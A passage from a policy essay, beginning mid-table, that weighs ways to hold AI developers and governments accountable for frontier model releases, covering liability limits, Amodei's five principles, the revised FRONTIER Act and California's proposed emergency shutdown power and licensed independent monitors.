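| Fiscal | Whoever funds it | Weak, unless it needs public money | Congress, through the budget |
| Legal | Courts | Strong once someone can prove harm | Strong over most agencies, weak over export controls |
| Market | Customers and investors | Strong, if they want caution | Very weak |
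| Peer | Similar organisations | Researchers and other developers | Other countries' AI institutes |
| Public reputational | Everyone who hears about it | Strong for consumer products | Strongest before an election |

The market is the obvious mechanism for holding a company accountable, but a careful developer can lose business as easily as a careless one, and the losses come after the model's launch. Peers can judge a model earlier if they have access, although rival developers may be reluctant to criticise a practice they share. For the most dangerous models, supervisory and legal mechanisms suit a company better, because a supervisor can require evidence before release and a court can enforce the requirement.

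States need the same two mechanisms for a different reason. A bad decision cannot bankrupt an agency, so somebody with authority has to examine it. Congress can also hold an agency accountable through its budget, as it did in July when members questioned the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, who wanted a larger one. Reputation helps hold both companies and states accountable, but only when people know who made the decision. A private letter to Anthropic and an unexplained launch at OpenAI both make it harder to know who decided.

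### Letting customers, courts and shareholders decide

If existing checks on companies are good enough, the public needs no new ones. A developer understands its model better than a civil servant does, loses customers if the model is bad, and pays damages if it hurts someone. A state can also take a developer to court without a licensing system. In November, the same week California published its AI safety plans, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

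A company can lose no more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, because it cannot pay more than the $1 trillion it has. The threat of damages therefore gives it only about a tenth of the incentive it should have to take care. Its shareholders have even less to fear, since they can lose only their investment and many have other assets.

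Liability also depends on what counts as careless. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and says complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. He also rejects the view that liability alone is enough, and Zvi agrees with him on both points. This seems right, because damages work well for moderate, provable harms, but when a harm could be large enough to bankrupt the developer, the public needs someone to check the model before release.

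### Justifying power to the people it affects

Deliberative theorists such as Dryzek think executives who can change strangers' lives owe them a justification and a chance to dispute it. Cohen and Suzor distinguish two ways citizens can hold governments to account. An opposition can compete for office, and individuals can challenge decisions through courts and ombudsmen. AI companies offer the public neither option. Interviews with people who work on AI, cited by Cohen and Suzor, suggest that commercial labs prefer quick consultations on narrow questions to letting the public help define the problem.

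Like AI companies, carmakers and newspapers affect strangers, but hardly anybody thinks they should justify every product to the whole public. People also disagree about what the public interest requires. Cohen and Suzor quote a description of it as an "empty vessel" that anyone can fill with their own values. A duty to satisfy the public could therefore give a veto to whichever group is best organised, and the #keep4o campaign suggests that this might not be the group most at risk.

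Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to the same people or to the same degree. The case for public justification is strongest when a release cannot be undone and could severely harm people who are not customers. Releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking into hospital computer systems meets all three conditions, while adding a new voice to a chatbot meets none.

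### Trusting a company with a mission

A company that puts its mission before profit might act on the public's concerns without involving the public. Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by Lawfare, and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has tried to get developers to compete on safety. His second essay explains that, to do this, he asks recruits who join because of one of Anthropic's good practices to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice.

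This approach is clever and places no burden on the public, but it spreads the practices that job candidates like, which may not be the ones that protect bystanders. The company also decides what its mission requires, and may interpret that mission differently when it talks to legislators. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy institute LawAI, praised Amodei's November essay but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Bullock as saying that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm.

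Bullock understands that people at Anthropic consider the draft a mistake, but he does not find that plausible. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they don't have to. A company whose leaders mean what they say about accountability loses little by supporting a law that would bind their successors. As a test, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

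### Giving the decision to the state

Moving release decisions to a government means that fewer people make them, and that those people also have the power to punish. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought that rules only large developers can afford to follow would let those developers write the rules and keep others out.

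Events in 2026 gave him some support. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a state bill on AI transparency was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In November, according to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions on exports. The Democrats have not shown that this happened. But an official who can shut down one company's model while his family may hold shares in another should have to disclose a lot.

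The answer to Le Pogam is that officials already have this power, in its least accountable form. No law set out when Lutnick could withdraw a chatbot, so he used an export law, acting by private letter, and no court ruled on his decision. A statute with published criteria, a hearing and an appeal would leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. It would not stop a president from telephoning a board, and it could still suit large companies, so the critics are right to ask who would write it.

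### Amodei's five principles

Three sets of proposals appeared in November 2026, and each would give somebody outside the companies more to do. Amodei's essay of 30 November, which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, has five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
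2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test every frontier model.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. It could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model may help build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast the whole industry's models improve.

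The second principle matters most for releases because it would let the government block them. The government could also stop training or internal deployment, decisions that SB 53 leaves to the company. As in June, Amodei wants protection against arbitrary decisions, this time through "a well-defined administrative process". That would close the worst gap in the June order if the process included published reasons and an appeal. The essay leaves much of this to legislators.

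The tests may be the weaker part. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Companies might then continue much as before with a stamp of approval, Common Dreams reports. Zvi worries that a determined company could game a mandatory risk report, and asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid these problems by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. This would leave fewer release decisions to make, but somebody would still have to decide which models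 the bill covered.

### The revised FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covered developers of models above the same computing threshold as SB 53, with more requirements for the larger ones. They would have had to publish model cards, manage risks under a written framework, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

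In return, section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The technology industry wants a single set of national rules, and has a reasonable complaint about paperwork, since state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. She would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

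This would give people outside California and New York a common set of facts about a model, and protect states that want to go further. The reported changes don't include a power to block a release. It is also unclear whether Trahan has kept the July exemption from freedom-of-information requests, because she had not released the full text by the end of the month. If she has, the auditors' work would mostly inform the regulator.

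Obernolte had not agreed to the changes either. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so the Democrats would normally need at least four Republican senators to pass one. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

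### California's shutdown power and independent monitors

California's plan goes furthest on emergencies. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to work on new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations would let officials order a model to stop if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

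Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But the power is for dangers that a developer cannot or will not contain, so it would seldom apply to an ordinary launch. It would also be of little use against open weights. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the recommendations concede that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. A proposed California ballot initiative would come closer to a check before release. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it would let a state commission delay some increases in a model's capabilities as well as issue emergency orders.

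The plan for independent monitors is probably better for everyday releases. The state would license the bodies that test models, and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. These bodies would test models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings. Officials might also assign evaluators to developers, who now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assigning them would remove much of that pressure, which is the main weakness of the present arrangements. Newsom has signed the two bills this would build on, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

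Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, and developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. These changes would help regulators learn of problems in time. The public would benefit less directly, since the monitors' unredacted findings would go to the state. Neither California's published recommendations nor the outlines of the two federal proposals include anything like the FDA's open meeting, where a person at risk can question a release before it happens.

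The recommendations have no legal force until California's legislators act on them. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, so they would have little more than two weeks to examine the bill and hear from the public.
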